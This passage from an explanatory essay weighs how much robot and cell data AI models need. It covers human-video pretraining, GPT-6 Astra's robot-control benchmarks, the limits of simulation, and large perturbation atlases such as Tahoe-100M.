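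The table understates the share of robot data, though, because these policies started from π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model pretrained on recordings from many robots. When Chen and colleagues trained ACT, the much smaller model from the ALOHA project, on the same mixed data, it stacked crates only 20% of the time. The two models differ in too many ways to credit the whole gap to earlier robot data, but SuperSuit doesn't show that ten robot demonstrations would be enough for a model that had never trained on robot data before.

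Even a suit whose joints match the robot's does not remove the embodiment gap. If the sensor on one joint reads two degrees too high, for example, that error is present throughout the recording. The team avoided this problem by training on changes in angle, where a constant error cancels out. When it trained on absolute angles instead, success at stacking crates fell from 40% to 5%.

EgoScale comes closer to testing a model that starts without robot recordings, because its pretraining used none. After human pretraining and the bridging stage, the team gave the robot one teleoperated demonstration of a new task, along with 100 human demonstrations. The robot folded a shirt in 88% of attempts. It unscrewed water bottles in 55% of attempts, after one robot demonstration for each of three bottles. Models that had skipped either the pretraining or the bridging stage failed. The bridging stage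 had included similar movements, though not these two tasks, so the robot was not learning to fold from one example alone.

Generalist makes the strongest claim about how little robot data is enough. It says it trained GEN-1's base model "without any robot data", on data from cheap wearable devices, so the model adapts to the robot and the task at the same time. With about an hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 reached an average success rate of 99%. The company's previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64%, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining averaged 19%.

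Those averages match the three tasks for which Generalist published comparisons: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. All three are repetitive, and the company acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. The comparison of GEN-0 with and without pretraining is good evidence that human recordings help. The jump from 64% to 99% is weaker evidence, because GEN-1 also had more computing power and new training methods, including reinforcement learning. Robots running GEN-1 fold a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. Generalist attributes this partly to the wearable recordings, which contain movements at normal human speed.

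Results from the company's next model suggest that the hour of robot data could be cut to minutes. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a model that can attempt a task when given a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds as input, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks such as opening zippers and jars. Ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations per task raised that to 83%. A person can record the demonstration with a pair of handheld grippers, so for some tasks nobody has to steer the robot. The tasks were short and simple, and Generalist doesn't say whether this model's pretraining included robot recordings.

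### Levine's objection to substitutes

Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence doubts that a model can learn mostly from substitutes for real data. In his interview with Patel, he compared a trainee pilot in a simulator with someone playing a flying game. The trainee pays attention to whatever will help them fly a real plane, while the player wants to win the game. Levine thinks a model trained on several kinds of data is more like the player, because nothing marks one kind as the real goal and the others as practice. He proposes making the model good with real data first, so that it can then make better use of the other kinds.

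Levine was talking mainly about simulation, but he takes a similar view of human video. In a blog post that Shao quotes, he calls such data "a source of knowledge about what can happen in the real world", to be used alongside robot data. One reader of Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* summarized its position as "supplement, not substitute". The reader's comment also describes an argument that a more capable model gets better at telling substitute data from real robot data, so it may learn one set of habits for human hands and another for robot hands. Developers could hide the difference, but that would remove information the model needs.

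The scaling results are the best evidence against this objection. EgoScale kept the robot demonstrations fixed and increased the human data twentyfold, and task completion more than doubled. If the model had kept the two kinds of data separate, the extra human video should have helped the robot very little. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports the same pattern. With 5.6 hours of data for the final task, success rose with the amount of pretraining data, even though different people had collected the pretraining and task data in different places. Liu and colleagues also found that more human video improved their model's predictions for robots.

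These results count against Levine's order of training, since EgoScale and GEN-1 began with human data and added robots last. They answer the argument about capable models less well, because EgoScale varied the amount of data, not the size of the model. There is also some evidence for starting with robots. Zheng and colleagues cite another group's finding that pretraining on data from many different bodies can enable a model to learn from people. According to Shao, Physical Intelligence has itself tested mixtures of human video and teleoperation.

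Levine is right so far that human data can't replace robot data. Zheng and colleagues say that human recordings amplify robot data rather than replace it, and GEN-0 had its highest success rates when it also had plenty of data for the final task. The remaining disagreement is over how much robot data is needed. Generalist thinks that roughly an hour per task can be enough, while Physical Intelligence starts from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

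The right proportion may depend on the robot's hands. Another reader of Levine's essay argued that people are one more kind of body to learn from, and that a robot hand with fingers has more in common with a human hand than with a two-fingered gripper. If so, human recordings should become more useful as robot hands improve. They already help the Unitree G1, which has only three fingers on each hand. Pretraining on human video raised its success rates by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks that Zheng and colleagues tried.

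## The case that general-purpose models need little robot data

Since September 2026, some researchers have taken more seriously the idea that controlling a robot is one more use of general intelligence. A model that can recognise objects, plan, and notice when an attempt has failed may already have most of what it needs to control a robot. If so, it would need to learn only a few facts about the particular robot. The case for recording robots or people rests on a different assumption, that a robot policy has to learn from a great deal of recorded movement.

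OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and described it in *GPT-6 Astra* as a general-purpose model that is good at using computers. A week later, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised policies such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movement.

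Earlier language models mostly left a robot's movements to other software. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to split a job, such as cleaning up a spill, into steps that separate software carried out. A year later, Google's RT-2 produced gripper positions directly, but only after training on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a test in which none of twelve leading models could, in a single attempt, write robot programs as reliable as human-written ones. In July 2026, Anthropic found that general-purpose models still could not control humanoid robots without a policy trained for the purpose.

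### How Astra moves an arm

A study led by the Chinese company SenseTime, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), describes the control loop. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra receives images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, along with the measured positions of its joints and grippers. It reasons about these inputs and outputs a target position and angle for each gripper, with a command to open or close. Each target can be at most 5 cm from the gripper's current position, so moving 30 cm takes at least six targets. Astra gets new images after each request and chooses the next movement.

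Ordinary control software works out how the joints must turn, a calculation called inverse kinematics. Suppose a flat arm has two 30 cm segments, with a shoulder angle θ₁ and an elbow angle θ₂. The gripper's position in centimetres is

x = 30 cos θ₁ + 30 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = 30 sin θ₁ + 30 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

With the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, the gripper is at (30, 30). If Astra outputs the target (35, 30), the software has to find the angles that put the gripper there, which are about 0.8° and 79.6°. A real arm has more joints and moves in three dimensions, but the principle is the same.

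Leaving the choice of joint angles to software helps a lot. When the SenseTime-led team had Astra choose them, its success rate on RoboDojo fell from 15.6% to 9.7%. On BEHAVIOR, a set of simulated household chores, switching from joint angles to gripper positions raised the success rate from 1% to 37%.

This loop doesn't require a model trained on robot recordings, but it gives Astra little control over force. In RoboDojo, the gripper command is only "open" or "close", so Astra could decide to pick up the 44 mm wooden block from the earlier example but couldn't choose how hard to squeeze it.

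### Practice without a robot

If a general-purpose model does need practice, simulation might provide it. A physics simulator advances time in steps of a few milliseconds or less. At each step, it calculates the forces on every object, updates their speeds and positions, and draws what the robot's cameras would see. Developers can run thousands of copies at once and reset them instantly, without damaging any equipment. The simulator also tracks the exact position of every object, so scripts can use those positions to generate demonstrations.

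Astra can do some of the work of building the scenes. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports that the researcher Lingxiao Guo gave Astra video and movement data from real robot demonstrations, and that Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene and estimated its physical properties in a simulator (*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？*, 2026). Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate both simulated environments and training data.

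Simulators are least reliable when objects touch. A two-fingered gripper holds a block by friction, and the block stays put only if

2μF ≥ mg

where F is the force from each finger, mg is the block's weight and μ measures how much friction there is between finger and block. A 200 g block weighs about 2 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with 2 newtons. If the real block is dusty and μ is 0.25, each finger needs 4 newtons, so a policy that learned to press with 3 newtons in simulation will drop it. Developers can vary μ during training so that the policy learns a grip that works across the whole range. But a grip firm enough for the slipperiest block might crush a potato crisp.

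Rigid parts that fit closely together are even harder to simulate, because a tiny error in position causes a large error in force. If a plug pressed against a socket behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, an overlap of 0.1 mm produces a force of 10 newtons. If the simulated plug is 0.1 mm too narrow, it may slide in where the real one would jam.

Soft objects are hard to simulate because they can move in so many ways. Six numbers describe a block's position and angle, but a simulated T-shirt may consist of thousands of connected points, with folds that rub against each other. A small error in one fold changes where the next one forms.

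Learned world models avoid some of this by replacing hand-written physics with a neural network that predicts what the cameras will see after an action. Such a model can learn from video how cloth tends to fall, without anyone measuring its stiffness. But video doesn't record force. The newsletter topicqueue's *LeRobot v0.6.0 Adds World Models, Reward Models, and an Open GR00T* describes a comparison between video world models and models that represent objects as 3D particles, and notes that both have trouble with soft objects.

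World models have not removed the need for robot recordings. topicqueue describes InternVLA-A1.5, a robot policy that learns from a video generator during training but runs without it on the robot. Its reported results were the best overall on six simulated benchmarks, but its developers had also trained it on 1.2 million robot episodes.

Simulation can still be a good way to tell which of two policies is better. NVIDIA reports that the ranking of policies on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlates strongly with their ranking on real robots. But the ranking could stay the same even if every policy did much worse on a real robot.

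### Near-perfect scores in simulation

The SenseTime-led team tested Astra on twelve simulated benchmarks under generous conditions. Where demonstrations were available, Astra used them before the test to write itself notes, reusable code and examples of movements, without any change to its parameters. On RoboDojo, it had ten demonstrations for most tasks. The team also let it take up to ten times the usual number of steps on most benchmarks.

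Under those conditions, Astra succeeded more than 95% of the time on several benchmarks of tabletop tasks and humanoid movement. On RoboDojo, the extra steps raised its success rate from 27.6% to 81.9%, because it could often detect that an action had failed and try something else. They helped less on a test of following long routes through buildings, where it reached 29%.

The study sets many of these scores beside published results for π0.5:

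| Simulated benchmark | π0.5 | Astra, usual number of steps | Astra, up to ten times as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, varied tabletop tasks | 28.0% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| Bench2Dex, tasks for robot hands | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| DexJoCo, tasks for robot hands | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |

π0.5 did not get extra steps, so the fair comparison is between the first two columns of scores. RoboLab provides the best evidence that Astra needs little robot data, because it has no demonstrations to study. Astra beat all nine specialised policies on the list, the best of which scored 42.9%. On the other two benchmarks it had access to 100 recordings per task. It doesn't always win, though. On RoboDojo, a policy called Awomo-0.5 scored 30.6%, slightly more than Astra with the usual number of steps.

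Demonstrations raised Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% on four tasks from SIMPLE, a benchmark for humanoids. The eight RoboDojo tasks with no demonstrations of their own had the lowest success rate of any group, even with extra steps. But ten demonstrations per task is still very little compared with the more than 100,000 hours of recorded movement used to train a specialised policy such as *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*.

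The team then combined Astra with a version of π0.5 trained on RoboDojo's demonstrations. π0.5 proposed movements, and Astra accepted, changed or rejected them. With the usual number of steps, π0.5 alone succeeded 6.9% of the time, Astra with demonstrations 29.7%, and the two together 54.2%. These figures are averages over five groups of tasks, so Astra's differs slightly from the 27.6% above. Another team's combination of Astra and π0.5 reached 48% on part of RoboDojo, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026).

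The combined result counts against the view that robot data will become unnecessary. π0.5 performed poorly on these tasks by itself, but it had learned something about movement from robot recordings that Astra could not infer from ten demonstrations.

### Results on real robots

The SenseTime-led team tested Astra on eight kinds of real robot without giving it any demonstrations. Astra received facts such as joint limits and camera positions, and for some robots a person also wrote advice about where to grip. Huxiu reports two further sets of trials, and Vasily Toropov of the data company Toloka ran another.

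| Task on a real robot | Successes by GPT-6 Astra | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | SenseTime-led study |
| Putting a red block in a bowl | 19 of 20 | Huxiu |
| Picking a named object and putting it in the right container | 90% of 20 scenes | Toropov |
| Folding cloth with one arm, a Franka 3 | 2 of 4 | SenseTime-led study |
| Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot | 2 of 20 | Huxiu |
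| Inserting a plug into a socket, on three robots | 0 of 11 | SenseTime-led study |

Astra does well only on tasks that tolerate errors of a few millimetres. It failed to insert a plug eleven times in a row. That doesn't prove it can't, since a robot that succeeds 24% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all eleven attempts. In simulation, by contrast, it plugged in a charger in all five attempts when it had demonstrations and extra steps.

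*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several ways of using Astra on the same two-armed robot. When Astra wrote an ordinary program to find objects and plan movements, the program succeeded in 30% of the harder scenes. It usually failed on unusual shapes, such as clamps, that the code had not allowed for. When Astra watched through the cameras and steered the robot itself, it succeeded in 90% of those scenes. When it chose from a list of ready-made movements, its success rate was only 25%, even on an easier test. Astra's advantage seems to come from watching what happens and adjusting, more than from knowing how to program a robot.

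Ember-0 is a harder test and repeats each task more often. XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, designed it around 16 tasks for a two-armed robot with no sense of touch. The tasks include moving a crisp without crushing it, tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, and finding a hidden marker pen. Each model gets 30 attempts at each task. Six identical workstations can run all 480 attempts in a day, and people label the partial successes, failed grips and collisions.

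GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, succeeded in 41.2%, or about 198 of the 480 attempts. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng, its success rate at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. It was also the first model to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

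There is less evidence on how specialised policies would do on these real tasks, and the plug trials did not include one. Physical Intelligence's robots have inserted Ethernet plugs and chargers after a few hours of practice, but with different equipment. The best direct comparison that ifeng mentions is RoboColosseum, which ranks policies on real SO-101s, a cheap robot arm that many hobbyists use. GPT-6.2 Astra took first place within a day.

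### Contact and force

The plug failures happened partly because the pins and socket were hard to see. On one robot, Astra picked up the plug without checking whether it could insert it from that angle. A missed insertion also tended to trigger a safety stop, which ended the attempt, whereas in simulation the robot could have kept trying.

Some of these problems are about seeing and planning, which better general-purpose models might solve without new robot data. In another test, one arm held a flower above a vase, but the flower hid the vase from that arm's camera. Astra moved its other arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. This ability is an advantage over copying people. The SenseTime-led team points out that teleoperated demonstrations rarely teach a robot to move a camera for a better view, because the operator can look at the vase directly.

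Robot hands are harder to control. When Astra used its own code to control one pair of hands, it failed all three attempts to pick up a toy. Astra succeeded in all three attempts when a person wrote the grasping routine. Those few lines of code made a set of demonstrations unnecessary, but the person writing them had to know how that hand behaves.

A fair test would give a general-purpose model and a specialised policy the same arm, cameras and sockets. If a later version of Astra could insert plugs reliably using only cameras and no demonstrations, it would be hard to argue that precise contact requires force recordings. If it succeeded only after someone added touch sensors or training on contact, the case for collecting robot data would be stronger.

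### Reaction speed

Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow and doesn't react well enough to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on the robot, which would need a smaller model of its own in case the internet connection failed.

GPT-6 Astra took an average of 15 seconds to produce each set of movements on Ember-0, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 10.1. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid, it spent about 90% of the time thinking, and each of its two successful attempts to pick up and drop a soft toy took over an hour. A four-legged robot may need a new command every 20 milliseconds. Astra controlled one at that rate for only five seconds, according to Huxiu.

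Most simulations pause while the model computes its next action, but the SenseTime-led team also built a simulated flat where time keeps passing. In one run there, Astra correctly chose to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but about 90 seconds had passed by the time the burner was off, and the egg had charred. In another run, Astra kept pushing a tap that it should have turned, and the sink overflowed.

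A general-purpose model can leave some of a robot's movements to other software. The G1's manufacturer supplies software that keeps the robot balanced as it walks. Using that software, Astra walked the G1 to a table and stopped in all three attempts. The same arrangement could work for other movements, with a slow model selecting each action and a fast controller carrying it out.

Astra's slowness creates a need for physical data only if the fast controller has to learn from recordings. It wouldn't have to if ordinary control software could catch a sliding plate or stop a pan from boiling over. A fast policy like π0.5 would need training, and although Astra's successful attempts might supply some of the demonstrations, these would still come from robots and be slow to collect. Testing both kinds of controller in a kitchen that doesn't pause would help settle whether the recordings are needed.

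### Cost and reliability

Astra filled a pen holder in RoboDojo in all five attempts, using an average of 55 million tokens and more than four hours per attempt. The SenseTime-led team estimates that each attempt cost $55. Using two real arms, Astra put pens in a holder in both runs, which took 11 to 14 minutes, but the team chose those runs to illustrate what Astra could do. Toropov estimates that his much simpler tasks cost about $5 per attempt.

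Failures make each completed task more expensive. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the robot-policy evaluation company Playground, reports that the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of tokens, including those used in failed attempts. That is roughly $11.50 per attempt, so even a model that never failed would cost about $11.50 per task unless tokens got cheaper or it used fewer of them.

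A specialised policy, by contrast, is expensive to set up because it needs data, but cheap to run. Suppose recording demonstrations of one task costs $10,000 and running the policy afterwards costs almost nothing. If Astra costs $5 each time it does the task, the specialised policy becomes cheaper after 2,000 times. A factory robot could repeat a task that often in a few days, but a household robot might never do so for an unusual chore. Astra could therefore reduce the need for data on rare tasks long before it is cheap enough for common ones.

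Reliability also divides the two kinds of work. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra is "not very useful" yet, although its abilities have shocked people. A success rate of 41% across Ember-0 is far below the 99.9% that Humanoid wants for production lines, and 30 attempts per task are too few to show whether a model has reached that rate. Failures can also be hard to reverse. In simulation, Astra knocked over a cup and set it upright again, but the liquid had already spilled onto the table.

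These models can now easily handle walking and simple sequences of actions, but they still struggle with many household tasks, even in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several of them control of a simulated G1. Each could practise a task five times and keep its notes. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, including every attempt at playing a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart. But in the models' 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes in total ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

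### How fast the gap is closing

These failures may not last. Success on Ember-0 doubled in about two months, and XDOF thinks models may soon solve nearly all of it.

Playground finds a similar change across many benchmarks. It compares policies by their odds of outscoring π0, Physical Intelligence's 2024 model. The leading policy's odds doubled about every five months for two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September. The top two policies are now general-purpose models. Policies made no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds on those tasks have since risen 21-fold. This is a strong reason not to treat the plug results as permanent.

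Recent progress is weaker evidence for when robots will become reliable. If the recent pace continues for a year, Playground expects the best system to complete nine in ten of RoboDojo's hardest real tasks, at about $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter. The faster projection rests on three months of data, and much of the rise came from two models released eight days apart. Improvement must also slow as success rates approach 100%, and the last few percent may involve the kinds of contact that cameras show poorly.

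Even if the improvement continues, it may depend on physical data. Playground believes AI developers have started to train their general-purpose models specifically for robot use. Language models control robots partly by writing code, and across 21 of them, robot skill mostly rose with coding skill. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher than expected from its coding results, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times as high. Claude Fable 5.2 was also well above the trend, and differences in general intelligence explained little of either gap. Some other new models followed the trend closely.

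Robot-specific training would produce that pattern, but so could better vision or spatial reasoning, and Playground acknowledges that public results can't identify the cause. Any robot training could also have used simulations instead of real robots. The best evidence that robot data matters is still indirect. π0.5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Astra on RoboDojo, and in Physical Intelligence's 2025 household tests, a general-purpose model without earlier robot training failed at every task. But the 2025 result predates Astra, so it may be weak evidence about current models.

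If Playground is right, customers using general-purpose models would need less robot data for each new task, but the models' developers would still have to collect robot data centrally. OpenAI once closed its robotics team because robot data was expensive, according to Huxiu. It now plans to build humanoid robots.

Developers could settle the question by training two copies of the same model, one with recordings from real robots and one without, and testing both on Ember-0. If the copy trained without the recordings did about as well, including on the knot and the T-shirt, robot control would be mostly a by-product of general intelligence. If it did much worse, physical data would account for part of the rapid gains since September.

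## The case for measuring cells in bulk

General-purpose models make up for some missing robot data by watching what a robot does and trying again. This is harder with cells, because each experiment takes about a week and destroys the cells it measures. Some researchers therefore want laboratories to run millions of these experiments in advance, so that models can learn cause and effect from the results. Ambrose Carr, who runs the data team at the nonprofit research organisation Biohub, writes in *4 strategies for scaling biological data for AI-based discovery* that biology has nothing like "an internet's worth of data". Carr thinks perturbing every gene in every type of cell would show what causes what.

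### The Protein Data Bank

Supporters cite the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins, as their precedent. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To find that shape by X-ray crystallography, researchers purify the protein, grow it into a crystal and fire X-rays at the crystal, often from a particle accelerator. The crystal scatters the X-rays into a pattern of spots, and researchers use software to calculate the positions of the atoms from that pattern. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers don't need a crystal because they freeze the protein and combine images of many copies.

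According to Naef and Bronstein's *Black-box data* (2026), thousands of structural biologists filled the archive over five decades. Google DeepMind then used it to train AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. This work earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biohub's leader argues in Time (*If AI Can Model Cells Science Can Deliver Cures*, 2026) that the same technology should be able to model whole cells and even organs.

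Repeating the measurements would be very expensive. RCSB PDB's *Impact* reports a 2017 estimate of $12 billion and a later one of more than $20 billion, which assumes an average of $100,000 per structure for over 200,000 structures. Macinchem's *PDB reaches a quarter of a million structures* gives a more recent count of 250,741 structures, and replacing them at the same price would cost about $25 billion. Naef and Bronstein put the cost of the original effort at up to $50 billion. These figures are rough, but even at $10,000 per structure, the total would be $2.5 billion.

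Protein structure was also an unusually favourable case. Natural proteins reuse a limited number of folds, and the archive seems to include most of them. Naef and Bronstein cite a study that applied AlphaFold2 to known protein sequences and found only one new fold, though they acknowledge that AlphaFold2 may be bad at predicting new ones. Researchers also had a clear question to answer and a regular competition, CASP, that measured their progress.

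If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species also gives hints about its shape. A cell's response to a drug is harder to predict because it depends on the type of cell, the dose and the time since treatment.

Models do much worse on molecules that the archive covers poorly. It has only about 6,500 RNA structures, compared with over 227,000 protein structures, and human experts still beat machine-learning methods at predicting RNA structure in the sixteenth round of CASP. Models also do poorly on proteins bound to drugs. Of 11,016 high-quality structures of proteins bound to small molecules, more than 45% came from ten of over 500 protein families. These failures support collecting more data, but they also suggest that the data must cover most of the situations where a model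 will be used, which will be much harder to achieve for cells.

### Thousands of experiments in one dish

Turning down 20,000 genes separately would take at least 20,000 dishes. A pooled experiment such as Perturb-seq puts all the cells in one dish and uses their tags to tell them apart.

The experimenter starts with a library of guide RNAs, short molecules that each match part of one gene and lead the CRISPR protein to it. In the version of CRISPR that turns genes down, the protein sits on the gene and stops the cell from copying it into RNA. A disabled virus carries the DNA for each guide into a cell and inserts it into the cell's genome.

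A cell that received two guides would give a confusing result, so experimenters use few viruses per cell. If the viruses land at random, with an average of λ per cell, the share of cells that receive exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 0.3, about 74% of cells receive no guide, 22% receive one and 4% receive more. So 86% of the cells with any guide have exactly one, compared with 58% if λ = 1. The virus can also carry a gene for antibiotic resistance, so the experimenter can kill the cells that received no guide.

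Once the guides have taken effect, a machine captures single cells in droplets. Each droplet also contains a bead that attaches two short sequences to the cell's RNA molecules. One is a cell barcode, which is the same for every molecule from that cell. The other is a molecule tag, which differs from molecule to molecule. The laboratory then combines the contents of the droplets, makes many copies and sequences them together. With invented barcodes, five of the resulting reads might look like this:

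| Cell barcode | Molecule tag | What the rest of the read matches |
|---|---|---|
| AACG | TTG | Gene A |
| AACG | TTG | Gene A |
| AACG | CAT | Gene A |
| AACG | GGA | The guide for gene B |
| GTTC | ACC | Gene C |

The first two reads have the same barcode and tag, so they are copies of one molecule and count once. The software therefore records two RNA molecules from gene A in cell AACG, where the experimenter had turned down gene B. Repeating this for billions of reads produces a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene.

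The company Parse Biosciences adds barcodes without droplets. It spreads the cells across a plate of wells, adds a different barcode in each well, then mixes the cells together and repeats the process. Three rounds with 96 wells would give 96³ = 884,736 possible combinations of barcodes, so two cells are unlikely to get the same combination unless there are a great many cells.

### How pooling reduces batch effects

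Sharing dishes, reagents and sequencing runs among thousands of perturbations makes each one cheaper to measure. It also reduces batch effects, which are differences between measurements caused by the day, machine or reagents rather than the biology.

Suppose untreated cells measured on Monday average 40 RNA molecules from gene A, and treated cells measured on Tuesday average 30. The treatment may have reduced the gene's activity by 25%, or Tuesday's reagents may have captured 25% fewer molecules. If c is the share of molecules that a run captures, the measured ratio is

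(c_treated × treated cells' true average) / (c_untreated × untreated cells' true average)

In a pooled experiment, both groups go through the same run, so the two values of c are about equal and cancel out.

This method doesn't work directly for drugs, because a drug dissolved in a dish reaches every cell. Tahoe Therapeutics, a company in South San Francisco, instead mixes cells from many donors and gives each dish one drug. Software then matches each cell to its donor using small genetic differences that appear in its RNA. The company's first large dataset, Tahoe-100M, has 60,000 combinations of drug treatment and cell line, or about 1,200 treatments for each of 50 lines. Mixing all 50 lines in each dish reduces the number of dishes from 60,000 to about 1,200.

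Mixing has drawbacks too. Fast-growing cells can crowd out slower ones, and cells can respond to chemicals that their neighbours release. Mixing also can't remove batch effects between separate runs. If one laboratory measures only leukaemia cells and another only retinal cells, software cannot separate cell differences from laboratory differences using those data alone. Correcting for batch effects might then remove real biological differences.

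The drug developer Xaira preserves cells with chemicals and then freezes them, according to R&D World. This lets a laboratory stop many cells at the same moment and process them later, which reduces the variation caused by some cells changing while they wait.

### The main atlases

The Tahoe-100M dataset became public in February 2025 through the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto. It was 50 times larger than all other public data on drug-treated cells, according to Arc Institute (2025). The equipment belonged to several firms. UCSF's *Vevo Therapeutics Open Sources Tahoe-100M, the World's Largest Single-Cell Dataset* (2025) says Parse prepared the cells and Ultima Genomics sequenced them.

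Tahoe, Arc and Biohub are now paying for a successor. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, is building its Billion Cell Atlas by turning genes up and down with CRISPR. Illumina says the design covers 20,000 genes, each turned both up and down in 250 cell types, for a total of 10 million combinations.

| Dataset | Perturbation | Cells | Combinations of perturbation and cell type | Average cells per combination |
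|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M | Drugs | 100 million | 60,000 | about 1,700 |
| Tahoe, Arc and Biohub (planned) | Drugs | over 120 million | 225,000 | about 530 |
| Billion Cell Atlas (in progress) | Genes turned up or down | 1 billion planned | 10 million | 100 |

The planned successor to Tahoe-100M has only about 20% more cells but nearly four times as many combinations, so the number of cells per combination falls from about 1,700 to 530. Arc Institute emphasises the greater variety of drugs and cell types. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cells, so the error for each combination will be about 1.8 times as large. This is a sensible trade if a model can combine weak evidence from related drugs and cells, but it makes small effects harder to detect in any one combination.

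Illumina's atlas goes further in the same direction. Its average of 100 cells per combination is close to the median in Replogle and colleagues' much smaller experiment. The atlas had 150 million cells at its launch in January 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *JPM*, and Illumina (2026) reported over 350 million by mid-July, an increase of about 33 million a month. Illumina plans to reach 5 billion within three years of the launch, which would require adding about 155 million a month from July onwards, more than four times the earlier pace.

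The number of cells alone is a poor measure of how much data an atlas contains. Xaira's open dataset, X-Atlas/Orion, has only 8 million cells, but it has counts of more than 16,000 RNA molecules per cell, nearly ten times as many as other major atlases. Its total molecule count is therefore comparable to that of a dataset of almost 80 million cells with the usual number of molecules counted in each.

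Biohub is also funding new ways to measure cells. In April 2026 it committed $500 million to its Virtual Biology Initiative, and by October the total from all partners had reached $1.8 billion. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) shows that the total includes more than $500 million that the US National Institutes of Health had already spent on existing datasets, so new spending is closer to $1.3 billion, and some of that is for computing. Biohub also supports the Billion Cells Project, which coordinates 17 research projects and is separate from Illumina's atlas despite the similar name.

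Some developers are already training models on these data. Illumina used its atlas to win Arc's 2026 contest for predicting how cells respond to perturbations. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top seven teams all relied on real experiments.

### Data that people can't read

Luca Naef and Michael Bronstein think biologists should design more of their measurements for models. People prefer small, clean datasets that they can interpret, but a model may learn more from a larger and noisier one. Naef and Bronstein call such measurements "black-box data" because people need an algorithm to make sense of them. Both own shares in Proxima Bio, which produces this kind of data, although most of their examples come from other groups.

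One method, for example, measures how stable proteins are. Researchers attach each protein to a piece of DNA that identifies it, then add enzymes that cut up unfolded proteins. They wash away the damaged proteins and sequence the DNA attached to the rest. Repeating this with higher doses of enzyme shows how much each protein can withstand. The sequencer only counts DNA tags, but researchers used those counts to derive over 776,000 measurements of stability. Microsoft researchers used these measurements to train BioEmu, a model that predicts the range of shapes a protein can take.

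Researchers can also measure more samples by measuring fewer genes in each. The Connectivity Map, an older perturbation dataset, has 1.3 million profiles because its creators measured only 978 genes per sample. They estimated the activity of another 11,350 genes from patterns in other data, and the estimates were adequate for 81% of those genes.

The best support for Naef and Bronstein's argument comes from RNA structure, where the PDB has little data. Certain chemicals react mainly with the loose or unpaired parts of an RNA molecule, and a sequencer can detect where they reacted, which gives indirect evidence of the molecule's shape. Researchers collected this data for 40 million sequences. Models pretrained on it and then trained on known structures predicted RNA structure much better than a model without that pretraining. RNAPro, a later model that used this approach, did better on RNA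 than AlphaFold 3.

Naef and Bronstein also cite an experiment in which a model identified more than 90% of handwritten digits after training with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. This was possible because random labels spread evenly across the ten digits. For every 100 randomly labelled images of a 3, each digit gets about ten labels, and the one correctly labelled image brings the total for 3 to about eleven. With enough images, the model can detect this small excess.

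Unlike random noise, batch effects don't average out. If one laboratory's reagents always miss certain RNA molecules, another million cells from that laboratory will have the same gap. The digit experiment therefore supports tolerating random noise but gives little support for ignoring differences between laboratories. Naef and Bronstein accept part of this point. They want laboratories to publish raw readings with standardised details of how they took them, and they think models need small, clean datasets for testing.

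### Collecting in the wild

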